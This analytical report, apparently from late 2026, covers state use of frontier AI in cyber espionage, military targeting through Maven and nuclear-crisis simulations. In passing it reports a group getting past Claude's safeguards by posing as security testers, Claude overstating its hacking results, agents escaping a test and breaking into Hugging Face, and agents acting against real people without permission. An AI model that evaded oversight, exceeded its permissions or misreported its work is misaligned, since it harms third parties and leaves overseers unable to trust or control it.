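In the best-known case, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it considered Chinese and state-sponsored had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for espionage. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at four to six important decisions in each campaign. The group got around Claude's safeguards by claiming to carry out legitimate security tests.

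Several security researchers doubted this account. Anthropic did not publish the technical traces, such as network addresses or samples of code, that would have let others check who was responsible. It also did not explain how it had measured AI's share of the work, and critics pointed out that a dramatic story also advertises the company's product. The group mostly used ordinary, publicly available hacking tools. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude often exaggerated its results, for example by claiming to have found passwords that didn't work. A few break-ins among 30 targets is a modest result that human teams have often achieved. If the account is right, the operation was new in needing so few people.

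Later evidence is thinner. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese government hackers had used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. Booz Allen is a consultancy that sells cyber services and recommends that the United States do more in this area. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions "AI-enabled". That term doesn't establish how much AI contributed or whether a state was responsible. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that the NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably by Russia, China or other hostile states.

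The public record is also biased towards foreign abuse of models hosted by American companies. These companies can see how customers use the models they host, and they report some of the abuse they find. They can't see what a state does with an open-weight model on its own machines, and they have little reason to expose operations by their own government. The NSA reportedly uses Mythos, but this could be for attack or defence, since the agency also protects America's most sensitive systems.

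### How governments get models early

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often gave it versions of their models with reduced safeguards, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gold (*Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, 2026) that CAISI had far fewer staff and much less computing power than the companies whose models it tested.

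President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 expanded the NSA's role by authorising it to decide when a system counts as a "covered frontier model" (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). Officials had 60 days to develop a classified test for this and a voluntary process for developers, according to DeCesare (2026), in *What Trump's Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean*. The order rules out mandatory licences. Developers can give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. In August the White House told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, so the government gets no such early access to models that any rival can download.

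On 27 August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". He didn't name the companies the NSA was talking to, or confirm that any had given it an unreleased model. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* lists several forms that access could take, including a service run by the company and a copy of the model in a government-controlled environment. By October the NSA had a Super Intelligence Security Center, which NSA (2026) lists as a co-author of advice on handling AI incidents.

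Britain gets early access as well. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, shortly before OpenAI released it. AISI completed 12 runs on Zero Energy in that time, but a government would need longer to search its own software for flaws and repair them.

A government agency can use early access to a frontier model equally well to repair software or to attack it. Testers remove the model's safeguards and ask it to break into a protected network to see whether it can. If it finds a real zero-day, the agency can tell the software's maker or keep the flaw for an operation. The AI company may be able to see which systems the agency is studying if it runs the service, but outsiders can't see this if the agency runs its own copy.

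Governments were deciding whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret long before AI. Under rules the White House published in 2017, American agencies meet to make this decision. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report new flaws to its industry ministry within two days. Microsoft warned in 2022 that the Chinese government might use these reports to stockpile flaws. A frontier model could increase the number of flaws that pass through both systems, and a committee used to reviewing a handful of cases might face hundreds.

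### Repairing or stockpiling during a lead

A state that gets a model before its rival has one as good can use the lead to find and repair flaws in its own systems. If this work takes longer than the lead, its systems stay exposed for the difference. For example, if the work takes four months, a state with a six-month lead finishes two months before its rival catches up, while a state with a one-month lead is exposed for three months.

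AISI's measurements suggest how large L might be against a rival that relies on open-weight models. In 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, got as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months before. If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between March and June 2027. This fits NCSC's forecast that open-weight models will reach this level during 2027. An American agency with 30 days' early access would have at least five to eight months before such a rival had an equivalent model.

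A rival could shorten that by stealing a model or bypassing the safeguards on one sold publicly. It might also have better models than those it has made public. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy whom Klare quotes, thinks Beijing may be closer to having its own equivalent of Mythos than many American policymakers hope.

The state could instead keep the flaws secret and use them. But a stockpile loses value as others find the same flaws. If each flaw has a chance r of discovery in a given month, the share still secret after t months is

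share = (1 − r)^t

If r, the share of the stockpile lost each month, is 5%, then 74% of the stockpile survives six months. If capable models spread and r rises to 30%, only 12% does. These rates are illustrative, but faster losses give a state that expects its lead to end soon a reason to exploit the flaws it has stockpiled early. An intruder that enters a network before a flaw is repaired can stay afterwards unless the defender finds and removes it. A lead of a few months could therefore give a state access to a rival's networks for years.

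It is hard for a government to fix a flaw in its own systems and still use it to attack a rival, because much of the world uses the same operating systems and network equipment. When a company releases a patch for American users, Chinese users can install it too. If a government agency keeps the flaw secret so it can use it in an attack, its own country's hospitals and power companies stay exposed. The choice is easier when only the rival uses the flawed product, so a country that replaces foreign software with its own can keep more flaws in foreign products secret without endangering itself.

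The NSA's experience with a Windows flaw shows how exploiting software flaws can go wrong. The agency reportedly used the flaw for more than five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's tool for exploiting it and published the tool in April 2017. The WannaCry attack, which the US and British governments blamed on North Korea, used the tool a month later and disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

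### Whether defence or attack gains more

The argument that AI favours defence starts with defenders' better access to code and models. Software makers have the original code and can have a model check every change before release, while attackers often have to study the finished product. Defenders can also get the strongest models legally, sometimes before anyone else. If models remove old flaws faster than programmers create new ones, zero-days should become rarer and more expensive to find.

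There is some evidence that AI helps cyber defenders. AI systems in a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 repairs, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. After an intrusion in July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. The June order also created a clearinghouse, which CSIS calls GOLD EAGLE, to coordinate how government and industry find and repair flaws.

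Attackers have the advantage wherever patching is slow. A model can write a patch in minutes, but a power company may have to test it on old equipment and wait for a planned shutdown before installing it. Some systems can't be patched at all. A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and a model can help them exploit it on unpatched machines. Haigh wants organisations to deal with flaws in exposed systems within hours, but many can't.

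Even perfect software wouldn't stop every intrusion, because attackers could still use deceptive messages and stolen accounts. In the NCSC's latest annual report, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: attacks on public-facing software, deceptive messages, misuse of valid accounts, and attacks on remote-access services. Weaknesses in encryption would be even harder to fix, because governments and banks would have to replace it across millions of systems. When the NSA warned about encryption in early December 2026, it cited discoveries by frontier AI companies as well as possible advances in quantum computing.

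An attacking state also has to control its own AI agents. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, and AISI found that agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations without permission. A state that relies on such agents could therefore attack a target that no official had chosen.

On present evidence, attackers probably benefit more than defenders in the first months after a jump in AI capability, especially when they target neglected systems. Defenders could benefit more over several years, at least in organisations that keep their software current and have people ready to respond to alerts. A country's safety may therefore depend less on having the best model than on how quickly its hospitals, water companies and ministries install security updates.

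## Military planning, targeting and command

Armed forces, like intelligence agencies, collect more data than their staff can read. A headquarters has to turn this data into orders, sometimes within minutes, and some of those orders kill people. The best-documented AI system for this work is the Maven Smart System, a program from the software contractor Palantir that American headquarters use to choose targets and order strikes.

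Maven grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017 and looked for objects in drone video. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that it now has about 80,000 users, based on a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. NATO allies also use Maven. In its defence review of June 2025, Britain announced plans to spend more than £1 billion on a "digital targeting web" of its own by 2027.

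### One strike, step by step

Suppose a headquarters is hunting a truck-mounted missile launcher that hides in a tunnel and comes out only to fire. Narrow AI, which does a single task such as finding vehicles in images, helps with some steps. A general model, such as Claude, can help wherever the work involves reading, writing or comparing reports.

| Step | What happens | Where AI can help |
|---|---|---|
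| Sensor data | A drone films the road near the tunnel | Narrow AI draws a box around each vehicle |
| Fusion | Video, radar tracks and intercepted signals appear on one map | Mostly ordinary software; a general model can search written reports about the tunnel |
| List of possible targets | Staff see the launcher on a ranked list, with coordinates | Narrow AI supplies the detections; a general model can look for patterns across thousands of them |
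| Courses of action | Staff compare the aircraft and missiles that could reach the launcher in time | An algorithm ranks them by distance, fuel and time; a general model can draft a plan |
| Legal review | A commander, with a lawyer's advice, decides whether the target is lawful and the likely harm to civilians acceptable | People decide; there is little public evidence of a general model in this step |
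| Order | The commander approves the strike, and an operator sends the order through Maven | People decide |
| Damage assessment | A drone films the site again, and staff decide whether to strike a second time | Narrow AI examines the images; a general model can review damage reports and propose new targets |

Much of the time saved comes from putting the data on one map. Drew Cukor, the retired marine colonel who first led Project Maven, says staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. At the American command for the Middle East, Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

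Palantir later added general models through a separate layer of software, which staff can use to ask questions about documents they upload or to set up assistants with access to their unit's information. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that these models could also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. Such interpretations are much harder to check than image labels. An officer can check the video for a truck on the road, but to check a model's assessment that the truck is about to fire, the officer has to read the reports behind it, and may not have time.

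### What is known about Venezuela and Iran

American forces used Maven in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. In May, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the military had used it for strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026). He didn't say how many of those targets AI had proposed.

A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that peak daily use of Maven's general models had risen by 4,425% and had reached about 20 billion tokens at one point. If that was the peak, the earlier peak was about 440 million tokens. Other use of Maven on classified networks rose by only 89% in a month, so much of the increase probably came from longer jobs rather than new users. The Pentagon declined to give examples of what the models had produced.

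Claude's role as the general model inside Maven is also well established. What Claude did in the Iran campaign is less certain, because the most specific account comes from unnamed sources who spoke to the Washington Post. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays their account that Maven and Claude proposed hundreds of targets before the attack, gave exact coordinates and ranked the targets by importance, and that the system also assessed the results of strikes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the same abilities. Nobody has published the list, so outsiders can't tell how many of the proposed targets were valid or how many the military struck.

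The evidence for Venezuela is weaker. American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026. According to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), the Wall Street Journal later reported that they had used Claude through Palantir. It is unclear what the model did, and it may only have summarised documents.

Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official who warned about inadequate training, said in March that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes her as saying that Claude sat "on top" of other software and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. Her description fits the public evidence, but a chatbot can still influence a strike, because an officer may read its suggestion and order the attack from the same screen. The Pentagon has since announced a network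 of AI agents for battle management and targeting, so her description may no longer be accurate.

America's enemies can use the same models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that an Iran-linked adversary had used Claude to try to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. The attempt is weak evidence of military benefit, but it shows that countries other than the supplier's own may also use its model in a war.

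### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the AI Acceleration Strategy, which has seven leading projects, on 9 January 2026. According to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, he argued that moving too slowly had become riskier than moving imperfectly.

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Try out new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
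| Agent Network | Develop AI agents for planning campaigns and managing battles |
| Ender's Foundry | Improve military simulations |
| Open Arsenal | Turn intelligence about enemy technology into new weapons faster |
| Project Grant | Use AI to plan and adjust deterrence |
| GenAI.mil | Give all staff access to frontier models |
| Enterprise Agents | Build AI agents for office work |

GenAI.mil was already running when Hegseth signed the strategy. There is much less public evidence about the results of the strategy's other projects. The strategy calls for new models to reach staff within 30 days of public release. The Pentagon missed that target by months when it added ChatGPT to GenAI.mil. In March the Pentagon decided to make Maven a permanent budget item, and it has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management system in fiscal 2027.

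Testing and oversight are too weak for the pace the strategy sets. In October, the Government Accountability Office reported on a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and four said its requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but these officials know their systems better than outsiders do.

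A headquarters can also lose access to its model when it most needs it. The Cipher Brief reports that OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use the company's models only through the cloud. An enemy would try to cut that connection. In March, the US Army began a project to develop AI for units with poor communications. Until such systems work, staff need to be able to plan without the model.

### The Chinese army

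Chinese doctrine has similar aims. China's 2019 defence white paper describes a shift towards "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI is central. According to the Pentagon's 2022 report on China's armed forces, the Chinese army also has a concept called multi-domain precision warfare. Its commanders would use AI and large amounts of data to quickly find weak points in an enemy's military system, then strike them with precision weapons. Maven could support the same kind of operation.

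Procurement records show what Chinese military units want to buy and which contracts have been awarded, but not whether any headquarters uses the products every day. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found more than 2,800 AI-related military contract awards from 2023 and 2024, though this count includes older kinds of AI. In October 2025, Reuters reported finding a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek.

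Reuters described a DeepSeek-based system from China's Xi'an Technological University that reportedly assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. The comparison covers only speed and doesn't show whether the assessments were good. One of the few documented signs of practical adoption is in health care, where DeepSeek has become part of the Chinese army's modernisation effort, according to an analysis that The Cipher Brief cites.

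China's army hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so it has fewer chances than the American military to test these tools in combat. Chinese defence experts have written about unreliable systems and poor data. But secrecy limits what outsiders can learn, and the evidence is too thin to conclude that China is far behind. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster and connects them better to data and command systems.

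### When a recommendation becomes a decision

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, covers systems that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Such systems must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, although even an American colonel responsible for drone defences claimed in 2021 that it did.

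A model that proposes targets for an officer to approve is decision support, not an autonomous weapon, but the distinction means little if the officer approves every proposal without checking it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software should count as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. On that view, the Pentagon would have to test both the missile and the software that chose its target.

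NSPM-11 ordered an update of the directive and, according to Crowell & Moring, requires a review every year after that. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had told senators in May that the policy "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from Iran. The Pentagon may not have finished the new version, which could settle whether an agent may send an order to a weapon and how much time a person must have to review the order.

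In April, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine but did not publish it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, Bloomberg obtained the text, in which the Pentagon anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of future wars may require complete autonomy. The Pentagon also warns in the text against relying too heavily on AI. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This does not contradict the doctrine's description of future wars, because the official was describing current practice.

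If officers changed from approving strikes to monitoring a system that acts unless someone stops it, a distracted officer would let a strike go ahead instead of holding it up.

### Fewer staff and less time

The most impressive measurement of Maven comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of US Army exercises. In 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. But an exercise is easier than a war, and the comparison doesn't include the analysts and contractors who maintain Maven and its data.

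An unnamed American official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that general models made it another five times faster. If the two gains multiply, a headquarters could handle 50 times as many targets. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, reports a matching rise from 100 to 5,000 targets a day. Nobody has published a controlled test to support these official claims.

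Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes an even faster pace: 1,000 targets an hour. With 20 people, each target would get 72 seconds of one person's time. That might be enough time to reject an obvious mistake, but not to find out who lives in a building.

There is little public evidence on accuracy. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that the army's analysts correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and that Maven's accuracy could fall below 30% in snow. Those figures are for older computer vision systems, and the technology has probably improved since. No comparable figures are public for the general models in Maven.

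Correct detections can also lead to wrong decisions. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American staff had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes this attack and also examines Maven's use in Somalia, which began in December 2017. It finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm there, but the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes earlier that year, which makes Maven's effect hard to isolate.

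### Automation bias

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how readily 9,000 adults in nine countries accepted a machine's advice. Participants made an identification, saw advice and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so the results may not hold for trained officers.

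The best evidence about how officers use automated systems comes from accidents. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. A later Pentagon review found that the batteries were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. Crews can also make fatal mistakes when the computer is right. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending.

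Heavy workloads make careful checking less likely. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each target that a system called Lavender proposed in Gaza, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The report relied on six unnamed intelligence officers, and the Israeli military disputed it. Changing models can also make checking worse for a while. Kahn told Scientific American that staff who had learned where Claude tends to go wrong might look for the same mistakes in its replacement and miss new ones.

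If N is the number of proposed targets, w the share that are wrong and q the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch, then

wrongful strikes = N × w × (1 − q)

If 1% of 13,000 targets are wrong, reviewers who catch 90% of the errors would let through 13 wrongful strikes, and reviewers who catch half would let through 65. These error rates are only illustrative, but the same arithmetic shows how a more accurate system can do more harm. If the system halves the share of targets that are wrong but the military strikes ten times as many targets, there will be five times as many wrongful strikes unless reviewers catch a larger share of the errors.

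The reviewer also needs evidence that the machine didn't use. On the first day of the Iran war, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab. It killed between 156 and about 175 people, depending on the source, and most were children. The building had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps still didn't show it as a school, so a reviewer who relied on the same maps would have approved the target too.

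It is unclear whether AI contributed to the strike. American officials initially blamed human error, according to Klare, while later press reports also mentioned ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon hasn't released its findings. More automation might have helped. Targeting experts suggested to Bloomberg that software could have compared the target with a public map and flagged the school. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, says militaries rarely ask for such features, so they don't get them.

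### Why faster targeting need not win a war

By July, the American commander in the Middle East, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively closed, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Maven can help a commander destroy a missile factory, but it can't predict whether the loss will make Iran's leaders accept a settlement.

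Targeting can also stop being what limits the number of strikes. If a headquarters can approve 5,000 targets a day but has missiles and aircraft for only 300 strikes, the other 4,700 approvals add little. Staff would gain more by using the extra time to choose the 300 targets that matter most.

Cooper's argument for speed is that American leaders can make decisions faster than the enemy can react. This matters most for targets that move. In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft spent weeks hunting Iraq's mobile missile launchers, and the US Air Force's own survey afterwards found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed any. Suppose a launcher stays in place for an average of T minutes and is equally likely to leave at any moment. If the headquarters needs d minutes to find and hit it, the chance that it is still there is

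chance = exp(−d/T)

A launcher that stays in place for an hour on average has a 5% chance of still being there if the strike takes three hours, and an 85% chance if it takes ten minutes. Destroying launchers quickly can save the ships and cities they would have hit, even if it doesn't end the war. A slower American campaign might have gone worse, so Iran's survival doesn't refute this argument.

By the same rough calculation, five more minutes of review would lower the chance of hitting the launcher from 85% to 78%. For a building that has stood in the same place for decades, five more minutes of review, or even a whole day, would usually make no difference to the chance of hitting it.

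## Advice to leaders in strategy, negotiation and crises

When leaders need to know whether an enemy will settle, and on what terms, they ask diplomats, generals and political advisers, who often disagree. They could also consult a frontier model, which would be available at any hour and trained on more diplomatic history than a person could read.

Suppose a rival's coastguard has seized a tanker and its crew. A foreign ministry could give a model the rival's public statements, its record in earlier seizures and the latest intelligence, then have the model play the rival's foreign minister. A negotiator could test an offer, such as a quiet payment for the crew's release, and see what objections the model raises. The model could also suggest options the ministry had missed, perhaps a neutral port where both sides inspect the cargo, and predict how the rival might respond to each. But a model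 can sound like the minister without making the decisions he would make, and if it gets his first response wrong, its predictions of the later ones are useless.

In 2022, Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning system, reached human-level play in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and can betray them. Diplomacy has a fixed map and a clear winner, so developers can train a system on thousands of games, but they can't train one on repeats of the tanker dispute, which happens only once.

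### What governments use and what they plan

Foreign ministries seem to use language models mostly for desk work, as the US State Department does with its chatbot. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) reports that the department also has a hub that encourages staff to try AI in diplomatic work. There is little public evidence that any head of government has relied on a model's advice in a crisis.

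Armed forces have gone further in applying AI to wargames, in which players act out a conflict to test plans. In March 2025 the Pentagon gave Scale AI a contract for Thunderforge, a system meant to help American commands draft plans and test them in simulations. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy also includes projects on simulation and planning deterrence. In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at the Chinese army's National Defence University had built an "AI commander" for simulated wars and kept it in the laboratory.

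Other uses are only proposals. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that the American command for Europe could give a model data on Russian troop movements and ask for ways to deter an attack. It also points out that planners can run many more wargames with models than with people.

### Models in simulated crises

To test models as advisers, researchers have asked them what a state should do in a crisis or had them play its leader. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but a model could still influence which options a leader sees.

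*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment. Five models, all now long out of date, each played eight invented countries through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how national security experts and OpenAI models advised the American president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. The researchers divided 214 experts into 48 teams and used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to simulate similar teams. They then compared how often the experts and each model chose each of 21 possible actions. They found no significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less.

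This experiment had mixed results, although later papers cite it as evidence that models are more aggressive than experts. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let an AI weapon choose targets.

The experiment shows more clearly the risk of using models to imitate particular people. The simulated advisers agreed with one another in what Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they did. If a foreign ministry had asked one of these models to play a rival's leader, the model might have behaved much the same whoever the leader was.

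Two larger tests come from CSIS, a Washington policy research institute, and Scale AI, which sells AI to the Pentagon. In the 2025 test, seven models answered 66,473 questions built from 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama model recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models often recommended milder action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

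*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the later test and covers nuclear policy. Eight newer models each answered 9,514 prompts five times, for about 380,000 answers in all. In the crisis scenarios, they recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time but recommended nuclear threats much more often. The share of answers that recommended either threats or use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

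The advice also depended on which state received it. Averaged across the models, this share was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% for the United States. In the 2025 test, by contrast, the United States had received some of the more aggressive advice. The two tests used different models and questions, so neither result shows a lasting bias for or against a country. Some of the differences may also be sensible, since real states have different nuclear doctrines.

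### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In these tests, a model gives one answer at a time, but in a real crisis each side responds to the other. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted its next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

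In 95% of the games, at least one side reached tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller nuclear weapons on military targets. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Full-scale nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level, and a rule that simulates accidents raised it.

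GPT-5.2 was cautious in scenarios without a deadline and lost all four of those games against other models. When the scenario had a deadline, it won six of eight games, and the median of its highest escalation levels rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. If deadlines made no difference, a split of wins this lopsided would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, which may have contributed.

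The game's rules explain part of the aggression. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. A player who made a concession while its opponent attacked would therefore lose territory, and the two sides could not agree on a settlement that both would count as a success. Real leaders can reach such settlements, as in 1962, when the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba after President Kennedy promised not to invade and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

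Payne's games also suggest that newer models still struggle to imitate a particular leader. He described one leader as cautious and the other as unpredictable and fond of risk, but each model kept its own style whichever leader it played.

### Why the same model gives different advice

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on the last move of an invented board game. The model advises a country that can guarantee victory by destroying its rival with nuclear weapons, and the rival can't retaliate. GPT-5.2's results in this test and the two others were very different.

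| Test | GPT-5.2's task | How often it went nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues (2026) | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Lead a nuclear power against another model | Tactical nuclear level or higher in 64% of games |
| Touchent | Advise on the last move of a game with no retaliation | Launch in 93% to 100% of runs |

The percentages measure different things, but they show that calling a model a hawk or a dove makes little sense. GPT-5.2's advice depended on what counted as winning and how the other side could respond.

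Small changes in wording can also matter. When the country was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to reason only in English, the launch rate rose to 93%. With an instruction to reason only in Japanese, it was 37%. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

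A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, with some randomness, and each word affects the ones that follow. If early sentences are about winning, later ones tend to be too. In the English runs, Sonnet launched in one of the 13 where it used moral words such as "civilians", and in 11 of the other 17. The moral words suggest that the model had drawn on a different part of its training, though they may not have caused its decisions.

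It is less clear why models lean towards escalation. Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down, and that models learn from this literature. Payne suspects that training models to please human raters made GPT-5.2 cautious until it faced a deadline. Neither explanation has been tested, and outsiders can't see enough of how companies train their models to settle the matter.

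Randomness alone can change a model's advice. In the nuclear benchmark, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24% of the prompts, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who asked only once would get one answer with reasons, and wouldn't know that another run might have produced the opposite advice.

### What a simulated crisis can show

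Simulations are useful for comparing models under the same conditions and finding their weaknesses. A government that learned of GPT-5.2's reaction to deadlines could test its own system with and without a deadline. But simulations can't estimate how likely a government with an AI adviser is to start a war. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests how models choose military actions, cautions that its results don't predict real behaviour or apply to models adapted for military use.

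One problem is that the models may treat the exercise as a game. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. People launch nuclear weapons in computer games without wanting to do so in real life. Human wargames have a milder version of this problem, since the experts in the Taiwan exercise knew that nobody would die.

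Another problem is that the test restricts the possible answers. When Jensen and colleagues reran some questions with "none of the above" as an option, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. Diplomats spend much of their time negotiating such conditions, so a test that offers only "cooperate" and "do not cooperate" leaves out much of their work.

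Research still lacks an experiment in which people make the decisions and AI only advises them. Researchers could give some teams of officials an AI adviser and others only human advisers, then compare their decisions. The result would depend partly on automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much, though a team might also ignore a reckless recommendation or find a good idea in it.

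### Seeing further ahead than an opponent

Apart from its temperament, an AI adviser might be valuable because it can look further ahead. Pruet and colleagues define planning depth as how many decisions ahead a planner can reliably work out the consequences. Some moves look attractive up to a certain depth but turn out badly beyond it. A side that can foresee the bad outcome can lure an opponent that can't into making such a move.

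In this invented example, Arden withdraws its troops from a border town. Its rival, Belmont, can occupy the town or stay where it is. Staying would leave Belmont's position at 0.

| Move | What happens | Belmont's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Belmont occupies the town | +3 |
| 2 | Arden cuts the only road to the town | +1 |
| 3 | Belmont sends the troops guarding its main port to reopen the road | +2 |
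| 4 | Arden seizes the unguarded port | −6 |

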